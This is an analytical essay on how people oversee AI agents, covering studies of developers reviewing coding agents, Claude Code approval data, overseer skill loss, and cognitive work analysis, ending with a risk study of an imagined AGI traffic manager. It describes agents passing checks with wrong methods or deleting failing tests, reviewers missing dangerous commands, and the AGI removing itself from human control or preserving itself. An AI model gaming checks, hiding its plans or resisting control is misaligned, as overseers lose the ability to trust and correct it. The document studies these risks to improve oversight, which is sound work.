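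The developers rarely did *real-time monitoring* (watching the agent while it runs). They glanced at its log, or became suspicious when a run took unusually long. One had found that an agent seldom recovered after a correction mid-run, and preferred to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that developers skipped monitoring because they had already cut the tasks into small pieces, which the agents finished quickly. If so, the habit depends on short tasks. Agents now often complete work that would take a skilled person a day, so overseers may not be able to go on ignoring what happens during a run.

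Developers talked most about *post hoc review*, the checking of finished work. They compared the old and new versions file by file, ran tests, or had another model check the work. One approved every line because colleagues made decisions that relied on the developer knowing exactly how the code worked. Others let agents "run wild" on prototypes. Reviewing was slow because the developers had not written the code, and one spent a long time working out how to change a font size. After each fix, they also had to review everything again in case the agent had changed something else.

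Two of these four forms happen before the agent has done anything, so a staffing plan that counts only review hours will leave out a good part of the work.

### The shortcuts they take

Dhanorkar and colleagues also describe four shortcuts that developers took when reviewing an agent's work afterward. Some checked the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed the plan. Many took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and one argued that with good enough tests nobody would need to look at the code. Others skimmed the agent's summaries and function names for anything odd. When developers knew too little to judge the work, they tended to trust the agent. One developer read every line of a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, thought the lines "looked legit", and shipped the feature.

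The researchers call these shortcuts necessary adaptations to more material than anyone could read, which seems fair. But they did not measure how many faults got through, so their study cannot show which shortcuts are safe. Relying on tests seems especially risky when the agent also writes the tests, because one misunderstanding of the task can affect both the code and the tests.

An agent's work can pass a check even when its method is wrong. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory whose members were testing how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex do ordinary research tasks. One task used video of fruit flies exposed to a small light that switched on and off. The agent was supposed to calculate each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, and then average across the flies. Instead it used one fly with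 plenty of data to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted error and the agent passed. The team discovered this only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer. The result was "numerically right but methodologically wrong", and with a different fly it could have been numerically wrong too.

In another task the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The lead researcher checked such analyses by plotting the left and right legs, which should alternate when a fly walks. But Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them without adjusting for this can shift every label by one video frame. The code would still run and the legs would still alternate on the plot, so a quick visual check could miss the error.

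The same team argued about how much of the method to put in the prompt. With a short prompt, the agent had to choose its own method, which made its wrong assumptions easier to see. A long prompt supplied intermediate steps and helper functions, but the project's supervisor worried that it could "smuggle a solution" into the test. In one small trial, the agent did slightly better with the long prompt but cost more to run. Anyone who delegates work to an agent faces much the same choice, because specifying more of the method means doing more of the work themselves.

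These scientists were evaluating agents, so they had the time and a reason to read the records of each run. A biologist with a paper to finish may have neither. The records can also be very long. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

### Less writing, more supervising

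Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed professional software engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025, and 95 answered both times. The engineers rated whether AI made them spend more or less time on six tasks. By the second survey, 82 per cent of respondents said they spent less time writing code. Reviewing was the only task with an average rating above "about the same", and it was only slightly above. None of the six ratings changed significantly on its own over the six months, but the balance moved modestly from designing, writing and restructuring code towards reviewing, testing and debugging it.

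Engineers reported doing much less writing, but not much more of anything else on the list. Vella and Blincoe propose that some of the freed time goes into *supervisory engineering work*, which means directing the AI, evaluating what it produces and correcting it. An engineer who rejects a suggestion halfway through writing a function is checking code, but may not think of that as "code review". The proposal is plausible, but it rests on what engineers wrote in their answers, and nobody timed the work. A questionnaire that lists only a job's old tasks can miss part of how the job changes, because it has no place to record new ones.

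The engineers felt more productive, but their satisfaction did not increase to match. In both surveys, 84 per cent of respondents said AI had improved their productivity. Among those who answered both, the share who said it had worsened their concentration, their mental effort or the feedback on their work rose from 14 to 27 per cent. Both surveys mostly predate agents and left out anyone who had tried the tools and given up, so the results may be too favourable.

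Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code, surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them (*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic 2025). On average they used Claude in 59 per cent of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of it. They preferred to hand over tasks that were easy to check, unimportant or boring. They also estimated that 27 per cent of the work they did with Claude would not have been done without it, which fits Woods's law of stretched systems. Anthropic's staff get new models early and have good reason to like them, so they are probably more willing than most to delegate. This makes it more striking that they delegated so little without checking.

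### Approving and interrupting

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked the user's permission before each action, but users could switch this off. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which draws on Anthropic's usage data, found that new users let the agent approve its own actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to more than 40 per cent among the most experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users.

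The two trends are consistent if experienced users stop checking every step and instead intervene when something looks wrong, which is called management by exception. But the logs do not show whether users interrupted at the right moments or what they missed between interruptions. Some of the rise in automatic approval may also come from people adjusting a cautious default to their own preferences.

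Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that step-by-step approval ever achieved much. Users approved 97 per cent of individual requests, though they rejected 39 per cent of the agent's plans. Most requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate is unsurprising. But almost half of command-line users had written a rule that let the agent run practically any command without asking.

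Anthropic then tested reviewers directly by giving 1,053 paid testers coding tasks in a practice environment. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. Anthropic's automated checker, auto mode, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers refused just six commands that the checker allowed, so using both would have stopped less than 1 per cent more of the commands than using the checker alone.

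The 13.6 per cent may understate how careful people are at work, because the company wanted to sell longer uninterrupted runs and the testers had no project of their own to protect. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier requests. Low stakes do not explain this drop so easily.

Anthropic began making the automated checker the default that August. When the checker blocks an action, the agent usually looks for another route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user about every action. Users therefore have to start reviewing actions again when the session is already going badly and they have had little reason to follow it, which is the takeover problem Bainbridge described. The default began to change only a year after Dhanorkar's interviews,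 which shows how quickly an observation can go out of date.

### Three months of reading transcripts

Developers chose their agents and wanted the results, but many future overseers will be assigned to check an AI system. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors with this kind of job on a university statistics course. A chat assistant helped 159 students with weekly exercises, and each tutor had to read at least five of its conversations a week and write feedback on how it had behaved. The assistant was not an agent, but people who oversee agents will probably also read records after the fact.

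The researchers attended twelve weekly meetings, ran two workshops and gave the tutors four questionnaires. The tutors found the workload manageable and had plenty of freedom in how they did the work. They disliked that it was repetitive and that they could not tell whether it made any difference. They had good reason to doubt that it did, because the lecturer wanted to check the quality of their feedback before letting it change the assistant. One tutor said the work was time-consuming "for the wrong reasons", since a tutor's job was to help students.

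In the ninth week the researchers changed the interface so that tutors could choose which conversations to review, save some for later, share them with each other, message students and receive comments on their feedback. They also used the tutors' feedback so far to revise the assistant's instructions. Tutors liked choosing their conversations, and their sense of mastery rose in all but one case. They also liked sharing conversations, and had already been swapping anonymised ones privately. Yet all but one rated the work as equally or less sociable than before, and they still doubted that their feedback mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude that no interface can give overseers a sense of impact if their interventions have no visible effect.

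The study had eight tutors and no comparison group, so it cannot separate the effect of the new interface from that of approaching exams. It also examined how the tutors experienced the work, not how many of the assistant's mistakes they caught. But someone making a forecast based on hours would have thought the job was easy and missed the reason people might stop doing it properly.

### Does overseeing AI degrade the overseer?

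Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, make the stronger claim that "oversight degrades the overseer." They argue that long use of AI weakens the critical thinking, vigilance and expertise that people need to oversee it. They add that if developers train future models on the approvals of tired overseers, the damage could spread to those models. Theirs is a position paper, so the claim depends on other people's research, which concerns several different things.

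The evidence that overseers' attention declines is fairly good. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as they reviewed more requests, which is consistent with the old vigilance experiments that Bainbridge cited. But the decline occurred within a single session, and the testers may well have recovered after a night's sleep.

The best-known evidence of lasting skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen but still did some examinations without it. They compared unaided examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with those from the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell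 from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The doctors were experienced, so a drop of that size within months is worrying.

The study does not establish that AI caused the drop. It had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could account for some of the drop. It did not follow the doctors long enough to see whether the loss grew or went away. It also measured how well they found growths without help, which is a different skill from noticing when the AI has missed one. Doctors who get worse at the first skill will probably get worse at the second, but the study did not test this.

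People may also fail to learn a skill in the first place. Anthropic ran an experiment in which 52 mostly junior software engineers built two features using a Python library they did not know, then took a quiz. Those who had AI help averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, against 67 per cent for those who worked without it. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, which is close to what an overseer needs to do. But the experiment covered one short session, and the participants lost nothing they had known before. It is therefore much more relevant to how companies train new overseers than to what happens to experienced ones.

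Some field evidence conflicts with a simple story of decline. Experienced users of Claude Code interrupted it more often than beginners did, though they may have been giving it harder tasks. In Vella and Blincoe's second survey, one engineer admitted to checking facts much less than six months earlier, while another spent more time than before checking whether code was correct, secure and easy to maintain. At Anthropic, some staff feared losing the deep knowledge they needed to criticise code, and others said they had become competent in areas they used to avoid.

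Mitchell and colleagues are probably right that people lose skills they stop practising and become less attentive during long runs of approvals. Their stronger claim, that overseeing itself causes the harm, is untested, because nobody has measured the same overseers of AI agents before and after months of the work. If the harm comes instead from no longer doing the task, overseers who still do some of it by hand may keep their skills.

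### Can developers represent other overseers?

Most of this evidence comes from software, and much of it from people who use agents heavily. Dhanorkar and colleagues chose such users because they expected them to show how practice would change, and argued that less experienced people would find the same problems harder. Heavy use has also become more common. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

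The argument from experience works for technical difficulties, since a beginner is unlikely to follow an agent's code if a developer with ten years' practice cannot. It works less well for motivation, because developers have the advantage of caring about the product. In their interviews, they hardly mentioned the boredom that the tutors felt. Samir Passi co-wrote the developer study, the laboratory fieldwork and the paper claiming that oversight degrades the overseer, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate teams would be.

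Oversight is also unusually easy in software, where developers can run tests in seconds, restore yesterday's version and leave an agent's work unread until the next morning. The biologists had no test for distinguishing a sound method from a lucky answer, and an air traffic controller cannot pause an aircraft to read a log. The habit of taking shortcuts probably carries over to such jobs, because it comes from having too much to check. The particular shortcuts may differ, so a forecaster has to watch controllers or nurses work to learn what they rely on.

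## Cognitive work analysis applied to future work

A record of how overseers work today goes out of date when their tools change, so human factors researchers have looked for features of work that outlast the tools. *Cognitive work analysis* (CWA) is a set of models for finding such features. The models describe the constraints on work, so analysts can work out how people could do the work as well as record how they do it now. Jens Rasmussen and colleagues developed CWA at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark in the 1980s, originally for nuclear power. Researchers have since applied it in medicine, aviation, the military and spaceflight.

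### Descriptive, normative and formative models

A *descriptive* model of work records how people do a job, and a *normative* model prescribes how they should do it. A *formative* model describes the limits that anyone doing the job must work within, but leaves the method open. The four forms of oversight that Dhanorkar and colleagues found among developers are a descriptive model. A company rule that reviewers must read every changed line is normative. A formative model of the same work would contain facts about software, for example that a change in one file can break another, or that nobody can restore deleted customer data without a copy. Those facts hold no matter who reviews a change or whether a person or an agent wrote it.

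Naikar and colleagues (2023) argue in *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* that descriptive and normative models depend on particular events and devices. One of their examples is Edwin Hutchins's step-by-step record of how the crew of a US Navy ship worked out its position. On another occasion the ship's gyrocompass failed and the crew reorganised the task, so equipment designed around his record would have supported only the routine version of the work. Descriptions also include habits that exist only because of today's tools. Procedures have the same weakness because their writers have certain tools and events in mind.

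A formative model can apply beyond current practice because the constraints it describes may still hold when the events and devices are new. It is limited as a forecast, though, because analysts find the constraints by studying present work and can mistake a habit for a constraint. The model also describes a range of possible ways of working, but not which one people will adopt.

### The five phases

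Cognitive work analysis has five phases, which start with the work environment and end with the people and machines that do the work. Analysts wait until the fourth phase to ask who does what, to keep today's division of labour out of the model.

Analysts begin with *work domain analysis*. The work domain is the system that people or machines control. Analysts describe its purposes and limits but leave out all workers, tools and procedures. They use manuals, interviews and observation to produce an *abstraction hierarchy*, which links the system's purposes to its functions, and its functions to its physical parts.

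In *control task analysis*, analysts work out what has to happen in recurring situations. They use a grid called the contextual activity template to show which functions matter in which situations. For the important functions, they also draw a *decision ladder*, which models the states of knowledge a person passes through between noticing something and acting on it.

*Strategies analysis* covers the different ways of doing each task, including ways nobody uses now. People under time pressure tend to recognise a familiar pattern and act on it, because comparing options takes too long. AI could make comparing options fast enough to be practical, and a list of current strategies would leave that possibility out.

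In *social organisation and cooperation analysis*, analysts ask which people or machines could do each part of the work. In *worker competencies analysis*, they establish what abilities those people and machines need. Rasmussen distinguished practised skill, the use of known rules, and reasoning from knowledge. A developer who approves routine requests by rule has to reason about an unusual one, so analysts would ask how the developer will recognise such a request and stay able to reason about it.

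Analysts can use the phases separately. Miller and Feigh used only the first two in their study of spacewalks.

### The abstraction hierarchy

The hierarchy has five levels. The spacewalk entries in this table come from *Preliminary Work Domain Analysis for Human Extravehicular Activity* (Miller, McGuire and Feigh, 2015), which is based on documents, interviews with four experts and about 26 hours of recordings. The entries for AI-written code are an illustration.

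| Level | What analysts enter | Spacewalk | AI-written code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Why the system exists | Achieve the objectives; keep crew and vehicle safe | Give users software that works and does not harm them |
| Abstract function | Priorities and laws that limit how it can meet its purposes | Balance and flow of mass, energy and resources | The value of each change against the risk of a fault |
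| Generalised function | What has to happen, whatever the equipment | Monitoring life support, tracking the timeline, resolving anomalies | Changing the program, finding faults, undoing bad changes |
| Physical function | What the equipment and people can do | Capabilities of suits, tools and crew | What the tests can detect and the backups can restore |
| Physical form | Where things are and what condition they are in | Location and condition of suits, spacecraft and worksite | The particular files, servers and records |

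Each entry links up to the reasons for it and down to the means it depends on. Finding faults, for instance, links up to protecting users and down to what the tests can detect. If a company replaces its tests with an AI checker, only the bottom two rows change, and analysts can follow the links upward to see which functions and purposes now depend on the checker. Some risk methods build on this kind of tracing.

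### The decision ladder

A decision ladder has two sides. On the way up, somebody notices a signal, gathers observations and works out what state the system is in. At the top, they weigh the options against their goals. On the way down, they settle what to do and plan the steps. Analysts can write each state of knowledge as a question. For a developer with a coding agent, the questions might be:

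1. Alert: does anything about this change need attention?
2. Observations: what did the agent change, and what did it run?
3. System state: does the program still do what its users need?
4. Options: could the developer accept the change, repair it or reject it?
5. Goal: does speed or caution matter more here?
6. Target state: what should the program do afterwards?
7. Task and procedure: what has to happen, and in what order?

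Experienced people take shortcuts across the decision ladder. A reviewer who sees that an agent has deleted a failing test may reject the change without considering the other options.

The ladder's questions are about the work domain, and a person, a machine or several of each could answer them. Naikar and colleagues stress that the ladder does not represent one person's thought process. This makes it useful for predicting how oversight will change. If an AI checker gathers the observations and reports that the program still works, the developer enters the ladder near the top and chooses between options based on the checker's answers. A forecaster can then ask how the developer would discover that one of those answers was wrong.

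### Technology first or work first

Miller and Feigh distinguish two routes from current to future ways of working. On the technology-first route, designers build a tool to solve today's problems, install it, and keep revising it as users struggle with it, until it is good enough or funding runs out.

On the work-first route, designers begin by imagining the existing work and tools in the future setting and looking for what would stop working. For example, astronauts on Mars with today's checklists and displays would lack prompt advice from Earth. The designers propose new technology only after this step, and they treat each proposal as a hypothesis about how to meet the demands they have found.

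Miller and Feigh prefer the work-first approach because it separates finding the problems from choosing the solutions, so designers are less likely to define the problem to suit a technology they already have in mind. It also limits the designs to ones that fit the expected work. The reasoning is sound, but the evidence is limited. It consists mainly of technology-first projects that ran into trouble, such as electronic medical records, and a single worked example of the work-first approach. Nobody has applied both approaches to the same problem and compared the results.

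The routes are also harder to separate for AI than for spaceflight. Spaceflight designers can take the signal delay between planets as given, whatever software they choose, but in AI oversight the new technology itself changes the work. A planner can still go work-first by treating the AI's expected abilities as part of the setting, like the delay, and the overseers' tools and rules as what remains to be designed. But forecasts of those abilities are much less certain than calculations of the delay.

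### Moving Mission Control's work into the spacecraft

During a spacewalk today, astronauts work with a crew member inside the spacecraft and with flight controllers in Houston, who monitor the schedule and the suits and help when something goes wrong. A signal between Mars and Earth takes 4 to 20 minutes one way, depending on the planets' positions. A crew on Mars would therefore wait at least 8 to 40 minutes for Houston to answer a question, which is too long if a suit is failing.

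According to Miller and Feigh, 28 per cent of spacewalks up to July 2016 had significant incidents that required immediate intervention from the ground. *Design and Development of Support Systems for Future Human Extravehicular Activity* (Miller, 2017) gives the count as 110 of NASA's 391 spacewalks. Most of the incidents were problems with systems or operations, but 12 involved injuries and 14 ended the spacewalk early. Some crews might have found an answer by themselves, so the figure does not show how often they would have failed without Houston.

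The modelling took most of two years of a four-year project. The researchers interviewed certified flight controllers and managers, who referred them to other experts, and watched archive footage of spacewalks going back to Apollo. They learned the controllers' vocabulary from the footage, which made the interviews more productive. They then mapped who passed what information to whom. Many people who knew spacewalks well could describe the astronauts' tools and tasks but did not realise how much the ground staff influenced events. A forecast based only on the astronauts' work would have missed the ground staff's work that has to move.

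The abstraction hierarchy listed far more functions than the researchers could study, so they chose two: managing the timeline (the minute-by-minute plan of tasks) and managing the life support system. Mission Control had organised its staff around these two functions, and controllers had to consider both whenever they decided anything else. The contextual activity template also showed controllers working on both throughout a spacewalk. The researchers chose the crew member inside the spacecraft as the future user. Scientia (2018), a magazine that explains research to general readers, described the challenge as translating the work of many people in Mission Control to a single operator.

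Miller and Feigh then drew decision ladders for the two functions. They wrote the states of knowledge as questions and asked controllers to criticise each one. They paid little attention to the processing steps between the questions, because those steps depend on current tools. For example, a controller may find an answer on a particular screen today, but a crew member on Mars will need the same answer and may find it another way.

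They turned each question into at least one pair of requirements. A *cognitive work requirement* specifies a demand, task or decision for which the operator needs support. An *information relationship requirement* specifies the context that turns data into the information the decision maker needs. In an invented example, the question is "Can the astronauts finish this task before they have to come back?" The cognitive work requirement is to help the crew member inside judge whether the remaining oxygen is enough for the remaining work. The information relationship requirement is to show the oxygen as minutes left at the current rate of use, alongside the minutes needed for the task and the return. Tank pressure alone would be data that the crew member still had to convert into minutes and compare with the time needed.

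Engineers expect a requirement to be, among other things, necessary, unambiguous, verifiable and feasible. Miller and Feigh judged that their early requirements met the usual standards except verifiability and feasibility, which they left for later. That is a substantial gap for a forecast, because the models had shown what the crew member would need to know, but not that one person could keep track of it all. Miller and Feigh then built prototypes and tried them in simulations.

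Requirements can also be derived from observation without CWA. Cabour, Ledoux and Bassetto (2021), in *Extending System Performance Past the Boundaries of Technical Maturity*, spent 43 hours with 12 inspectors of aircraft parts, for whom engineers were developing an automated inspection cell. They derived the system's functions from single tasks. From the task of noticing a nick on the upper area of a part, for example, they concluded that the system must detect defects, classify them and recognise the areas of the part. In four one-hour meetings, they and the engineers decided whether to give each function to the machine, the inspector or both. The machine would measure defects, for example, while inspectors would type in serial numbers that it could not read.

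This gave the engineers more direct guidance than Miller and Feigh's requirements would have, but it will probably become outdated sooner. For example, a better camera would remove the need for typing. Cabour and colleagues also expected automatic measurement to remove the inspectors' judgement about defects close to the permitted limit. It might, or inspectors might instead have to judge whether to trust a borderline reading. The researchers planned to test their assumptions with inspectors in simulated work, which is the right way to find out.

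### Who could do each part of the work

Designers planning automation often assign each function either to a person or to a machine. Naikar and colleagues consider this too rigid for work with AI, because the abilities of people and machines increasingly overlap and which is better for a task depends on the situation. They recommend the *diagram of work organisation possibilities*, an extension of CWA that Naikar and Ben Elix developed for human teams. For each part of the work, analysts apply criteria that rule people or machines in or out, and record every person or machine that *could* do it. This usually leaves many possible arrangements, and the analysts then design tools and training to support as many of them as they can.

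Naikar and colleagues give a hypothetical example from an ambulance service in which a machine calculates the fastest route to an emergency. A dispatcher overhears a colleague mention a blocked road and suggests a detour. The driver reaches the blockage, sees a way round across a golf course and takes it, and the machine calculates a new route from there. If the designers had assigned route-finding to the machine and approval to the dispatcher, their design would not have allowed for the driver finding a way round.

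For AI-written code, analysts might ask who or what could notice that an agent has deleted a failing test. The reviewer could, and so could an automatic check, a second AI model or a colleague whose own work depends on the test. The agent could also report the deletion, but the analysts would probably not accept its report as the only safeguard. After this exercise, the team would know who or what else, if anything, could catch the deletion when the reviewer has forty changes to read in a day.

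Some evidence supports sharing tasks in this way. Naikar and colleagues cite research on planning military transport, where the options a machine generated were usually obsolete because circumstances had changed. When planners could adjust the machine's settings and add their own options, they considered a wider range of solutions than they might have thought of alone.

Sharing helps less when nobody in the group can judge the machine's work. Naikar and colleagues point out that chess and Go grandmasters have sometimes been unable to tell whether a computer's move was ingenious or a mistake. They conclude that people may be unable to approve or veto such solutions, and that machines still fail too often to act alone. They propose closer collaboration, which works only if someone involved knows something relevant that the machine does not. They expect that someone always will, but that assumption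 needs testing for each kind of work as AI improves.

Analysts also have to know what a machine can do before they can rule it in or out, but they can only assume what a future AI system will be able to do. Naikar and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that nobody had yet demonstrated CWA on the kind of flexible human-AI system they proposed, and that CWA's treatment of intelligent machines needed more work.

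A current project at the University of California, Davis, shows why it is worth asking who could do the work. *AI-Enabled Decision Support for EVA Operations* describes a team of AI agents that would take over Mission Control's functions during spacewalks (extravehicular activity, or EVA). The agents mirror Mission Control's structure, each with a role such as planning, systems monitoring or physiology. This design builds on an organisation that works, but Mission Control divides the work among specialists partly because one person can follow only so much at once, and software may not have that limit. The crew would also have to deal with disagreements between agents, whereas the flight director in Houston now settles disagreements between people.

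### Do the purposes stay the same?

The case for applying requirements based on present work to future work depends on Miller and Feigh's assumption that the top three levels of the hierarchy stay the same whatever technology lies beneath them. If they are wrong, those requirements may not fit future work.

The assumption is most likely to hold for physical limits, because astronauts will still use up oxygen even as spacesuits improve. Miller, McGuire and Feigh also expected that somebody would still have to monitor life support, track the timeline and resolve anomalies once Mission Control no longer led the work. That seems likely as long as astronauts work outside.

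Spacewalks have not included scientific work since Apollo, but missions to Mars will. The top row of the hierarchy still applies, because "achieve the objectives" covers both repairs and geology, but the third row needs changes. Miller listed five kinds of work that future crew members would have to manage, and one of them, science operations, has no entry of its own in the 2015 hierarchy. Some entries in the third row, such as getting into and out of a spacesuit, also assume present equipment. If robots did the work outside, that function and the monitoring of suits would disappear.

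Miller and Feigh could correctly reply that the mission changed here, not the technology, but new technology often changes what people want from a system. Woods's *law of stretched systems*, under which people use every improvement to demand more, implies that this will happen regularly. With a good support tool, mission planners might fit more tasks into each spacewalk. The purposes would still be to achieve the objectives and keep the crew safe, but the crew would have less spare time when something went wrong.

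The hierarchy would not show the same pressure building up on code reviewers. However many changes the agents produced, the company would still want working software and somebody would still have to find the faults, so every entry in the top three rows would still be correct. But a company that used the hierarchy to plan staffing and assumed the old volume of work would employ far too few reviewers.

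The law is a generalisation from cases, and planners cannot use it to predict how large the extra demand will be or when it will come. It also has apparent exceptions, such as Roscoe's pilots, who kept at least some of the benefit of the glass cockpit once they were used to it. Planners should therefore not assume that new demands will cancel out every gain.

Analysts would do better to treat the purposes themselves as hypotheses. Miller and Feigh already treat roles, authority and technology this way, and they thought it important to assess whether each purpose would persist. A company could analyse one future in which the number of changes stays the same and another in which it grows fivefold. It could safely start early on requirements that appear in both, such as a quick way to undo a bad change, and leave the rest until there is evidence about which future is arriving. The disadvantage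 is that the analysts no longer have a single fixed standard for judging designs and must defend their choice of futures.

The *Sociotechnical Influences Space*, which Ashleigh Brady and Naikar presented in 2022, can help with that choice. It adapts a framework of Rasmussen's that investigators use to trace accidents to decisions at several levels, from government and regulators through company management to the people doing the work. Brady and Naikar use the same levels to identify what might shape a system that does not exist yet. For AI-written code, the influences might include a regulator who requires a named person to approve each release, investors who expect faster growth and managers who reward the number of changes shipped. Listing these influences gives the planner reasons for taking some futures more seriously than others, though it does not show which influences will prevail.

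### Slow work and missing designs

Two years of modelling is a long time when AI companies release new models every few months. Some of the delay is less serious because the upper levels of a hierarchy do not need redoing for each new AI model. Still, Naikar and colleagues regard the effort as an obstacle. After they analysed crews for military aircraft in great detail, their final design seemed to depend more on a general understanding of the work than on the details. They suggest trying coarser analyses, but admit that working through the details may have given them that general understanding.

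Some methods are faster than cognitive work analysis. MITRE's *Cognitive Engineering Toolkit* (2021) sets out steps for projects of six months to a year, in which a team interviews experts about their decisions, tabulates what those decisions require, and designs and evaluates mock-ups. For *Identifying cognitive capabilities required for optimal surface extravehicular activity performance*, researchers asked 15 astronauts and other experts about the mental demands of future spacewalks on a planet's surface. Such methods start from tasks and expert knowledge, so they depend more on present practice or on the experts' ability to imagine the future. A reasonable compromise for AI oversight would be to make a rough hierarchy in weeks, then draw careful decision ladders for the one or two functions where a missed fault would do the most harm.

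The other common objection is that CWA does not produce designs. Miller and Feigh accept this, and quote a review's finding that CWA leaves practitioners "crafting their own approach to design". They added the requirements to fill this gap, but these still left designers plenty of choice. The researchers built one workstation around paper tools and another around new software, both meant to meet the same requirements. This freedom is useful early on, when a designer wants to compare very different solutions, but it also means that a good analysis can still lead to a bad tool.

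CWA has a better record in design than the objection suggests. Naikar and colleagues cite experiments in which people worked better with displays based on some of its concepts than with conventional ones, as well as its use in designing crews for surveillance aircraft. But users of those systems could understand what was going on if they had the right display. For a very capable AI, an analyst might correctly conclude that the overseer needs to know whether the AI's answer is right, even though no display could show this. Bainbridge called that kind of monitoring an impossible task, and CWA offers no way to do it.

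## Finding risks by breaking a model of the future system

Cognitive work analysis gives designers a model of what has to go right in a future way of working. They can also use it to look for what might go wrong, by assuming that one part fails and working out the consequences. This needs no prototype, so it can begin while the design is still easy to change. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), AI developers assess risk mainly by testing systems they have already built, which can lead to major omissions. Conventional safety engineers also analyse risks before the design is complete.

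Two methods of this kind are *Work Domain Analysis Broken Nodes* and *EAST Broken Links*. Paul Salmon's group at the University of the Sunshine Coast (UniSC) in Australia has applied both to imagined systems run by *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI that can do the full range of human intellectual tasks.

### Broken Nodes

In Broken Nodes, the analyst treats each entry in an abstraction hierarchy as a node. For each function or value, the analyst asks what would happen if the system failed at it, and what would happen if the system pursued it at the expense of the others. The links between levels show which purposes would suffer.

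One function in the hierarchy for AI-written code was finding faults. If this function fails, faulty software reaches users. But an AI checker that pursued it at the expense of everything else might block so many harmless changes that developers found ways around the checker. An analyst who considered only failures would miss this second risk. The risk becomes more important as AI improves, because a system that is better at reaching one goal can do more damage to the goals it neglects.

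### Broken Links

Broken Links extends Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST), a method for describing how people and machines share information. Stanton and Harvey (2017), in *Beyond human error taxonomies in assessment of risk in sociotechnical systems*, introduced it on the premise that most accidents happen at least partly because information fails to get through. In 1987, for example, nobody told the bridge of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* that the bow doors were open, and the ship left harbour and capsized. The analyst works in six steps:

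1. Draw a network of the tasks, with links between tasks that depend on each other.
2. Draw a network of the agents (people, machines and organisations), with links showing who passes information to whom.
3. Draw a network of the information they use.
4. Combine the three to find out which information should travel along each link.
5. Remove one link at a time and, for each piece of information it carried, write down what could go wrong.
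6. Propose a remedy for each risk.

The analyst doesn't break links in the information network, because Stanton and Harvey hold that information goes missing only when an agent or a task fails to pass it on.

Researchers tried the method on a Royal Navy exercise in which Hawk jets fly low over the sea to imitate missiles attacking a ship. They drew the networks from official documents and interviews with one expert, who also commented on drafts. By breaking 19 links between agents and 12 between tasks, they identified 137 risks. One was that pilots might not report near misses to the "duty holder", who is accountable for risks to life.

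Stanton and Harvey also found that a remedy could move a risk to somebody else. The Navy had raised the minimum flying height to protect the pilots. But an aircraft flying higher is a poor imitation of a missile that skims the waves, so the ship's crew trained less realistically and would be in more danger in a real attack. Their background account already mentions this trade-off, so the analysis may have organised what the expert knew without adding to it.

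### An imagined traffic manager

McLean, King and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems*, applied Broken Links to a system that, unlike the Hawk exercise, did not exist. They imagined MILTON, a government-owned AGI that manages the roads of one Australian state in about 2050. It controls driverless cars, electronic signs and surveillance systems, and deals with drivers, police and government. A team of technicians, programmers and computer scientists monitors it.

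The researchers modelled this future system in three online workshops. They first discussed which present functions an AGI could take over, then made an abstraction hierarchy for MILTON. Six of them drew the networks over two days, using the hierarchy, an existing model of Australia's road system, published research and their own experience of road safety. The other two reviewed the result. The networks contained five main tasks, 33 agents and 41 kinds of information. People monitored only one of the five tasks, the management of the AGI. One analyst then broke the links in the networks, and a second checked the work.

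They found 363 risks, 141 from links between tasks and 222 from links between agents. Many risks belong to more than one type, so the counts by type add up to more than these totals.

| Type of risk | From task links | From agent links | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 65 | 118 | 183 |
| Efficiency | 51 | 81 | 132 |
| Public relations | 38 | 35 | 73 |
| Design | none listed | 26 | 26 |
| Environment | 7 | 14 | 21 |
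| MILTON removing itself from human control | 11 | 10 | 21 |
| Economy | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Compliance | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| MILTON preserving itself | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| All risks | 141 | 222 | 363 |

Many of these risks are unsurprising. An AI that manages traffic will do it badly without traffic data, and McLean and colleagues grant that this may seem obvious. A less obvious risk involved public relations. If MILTON reported too little to the public about its performance, people might lose trust in it and have it removed. The 21 risks about human control matter most to someone designing oversight, but they make up only about 6 per cent of the list.

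### One broken link from start to finish

One link in the network runs from MILTON to its human controllers. It should carry MILTON's explanations, behaviour and plans, among other things.

If MILTON's plans stop reaching the controllers, they can no longer check them against what they programmed MILTON to do. McLean and colleagues write that the controllers then do not know what MILTON is planning and cannot keep an appropriate level of control. They list this among the risks of MILTON removing itself from human control. To address this group of risks, they propose giving the controllers access to MILTON's "mind", including its data, simulations and plans.

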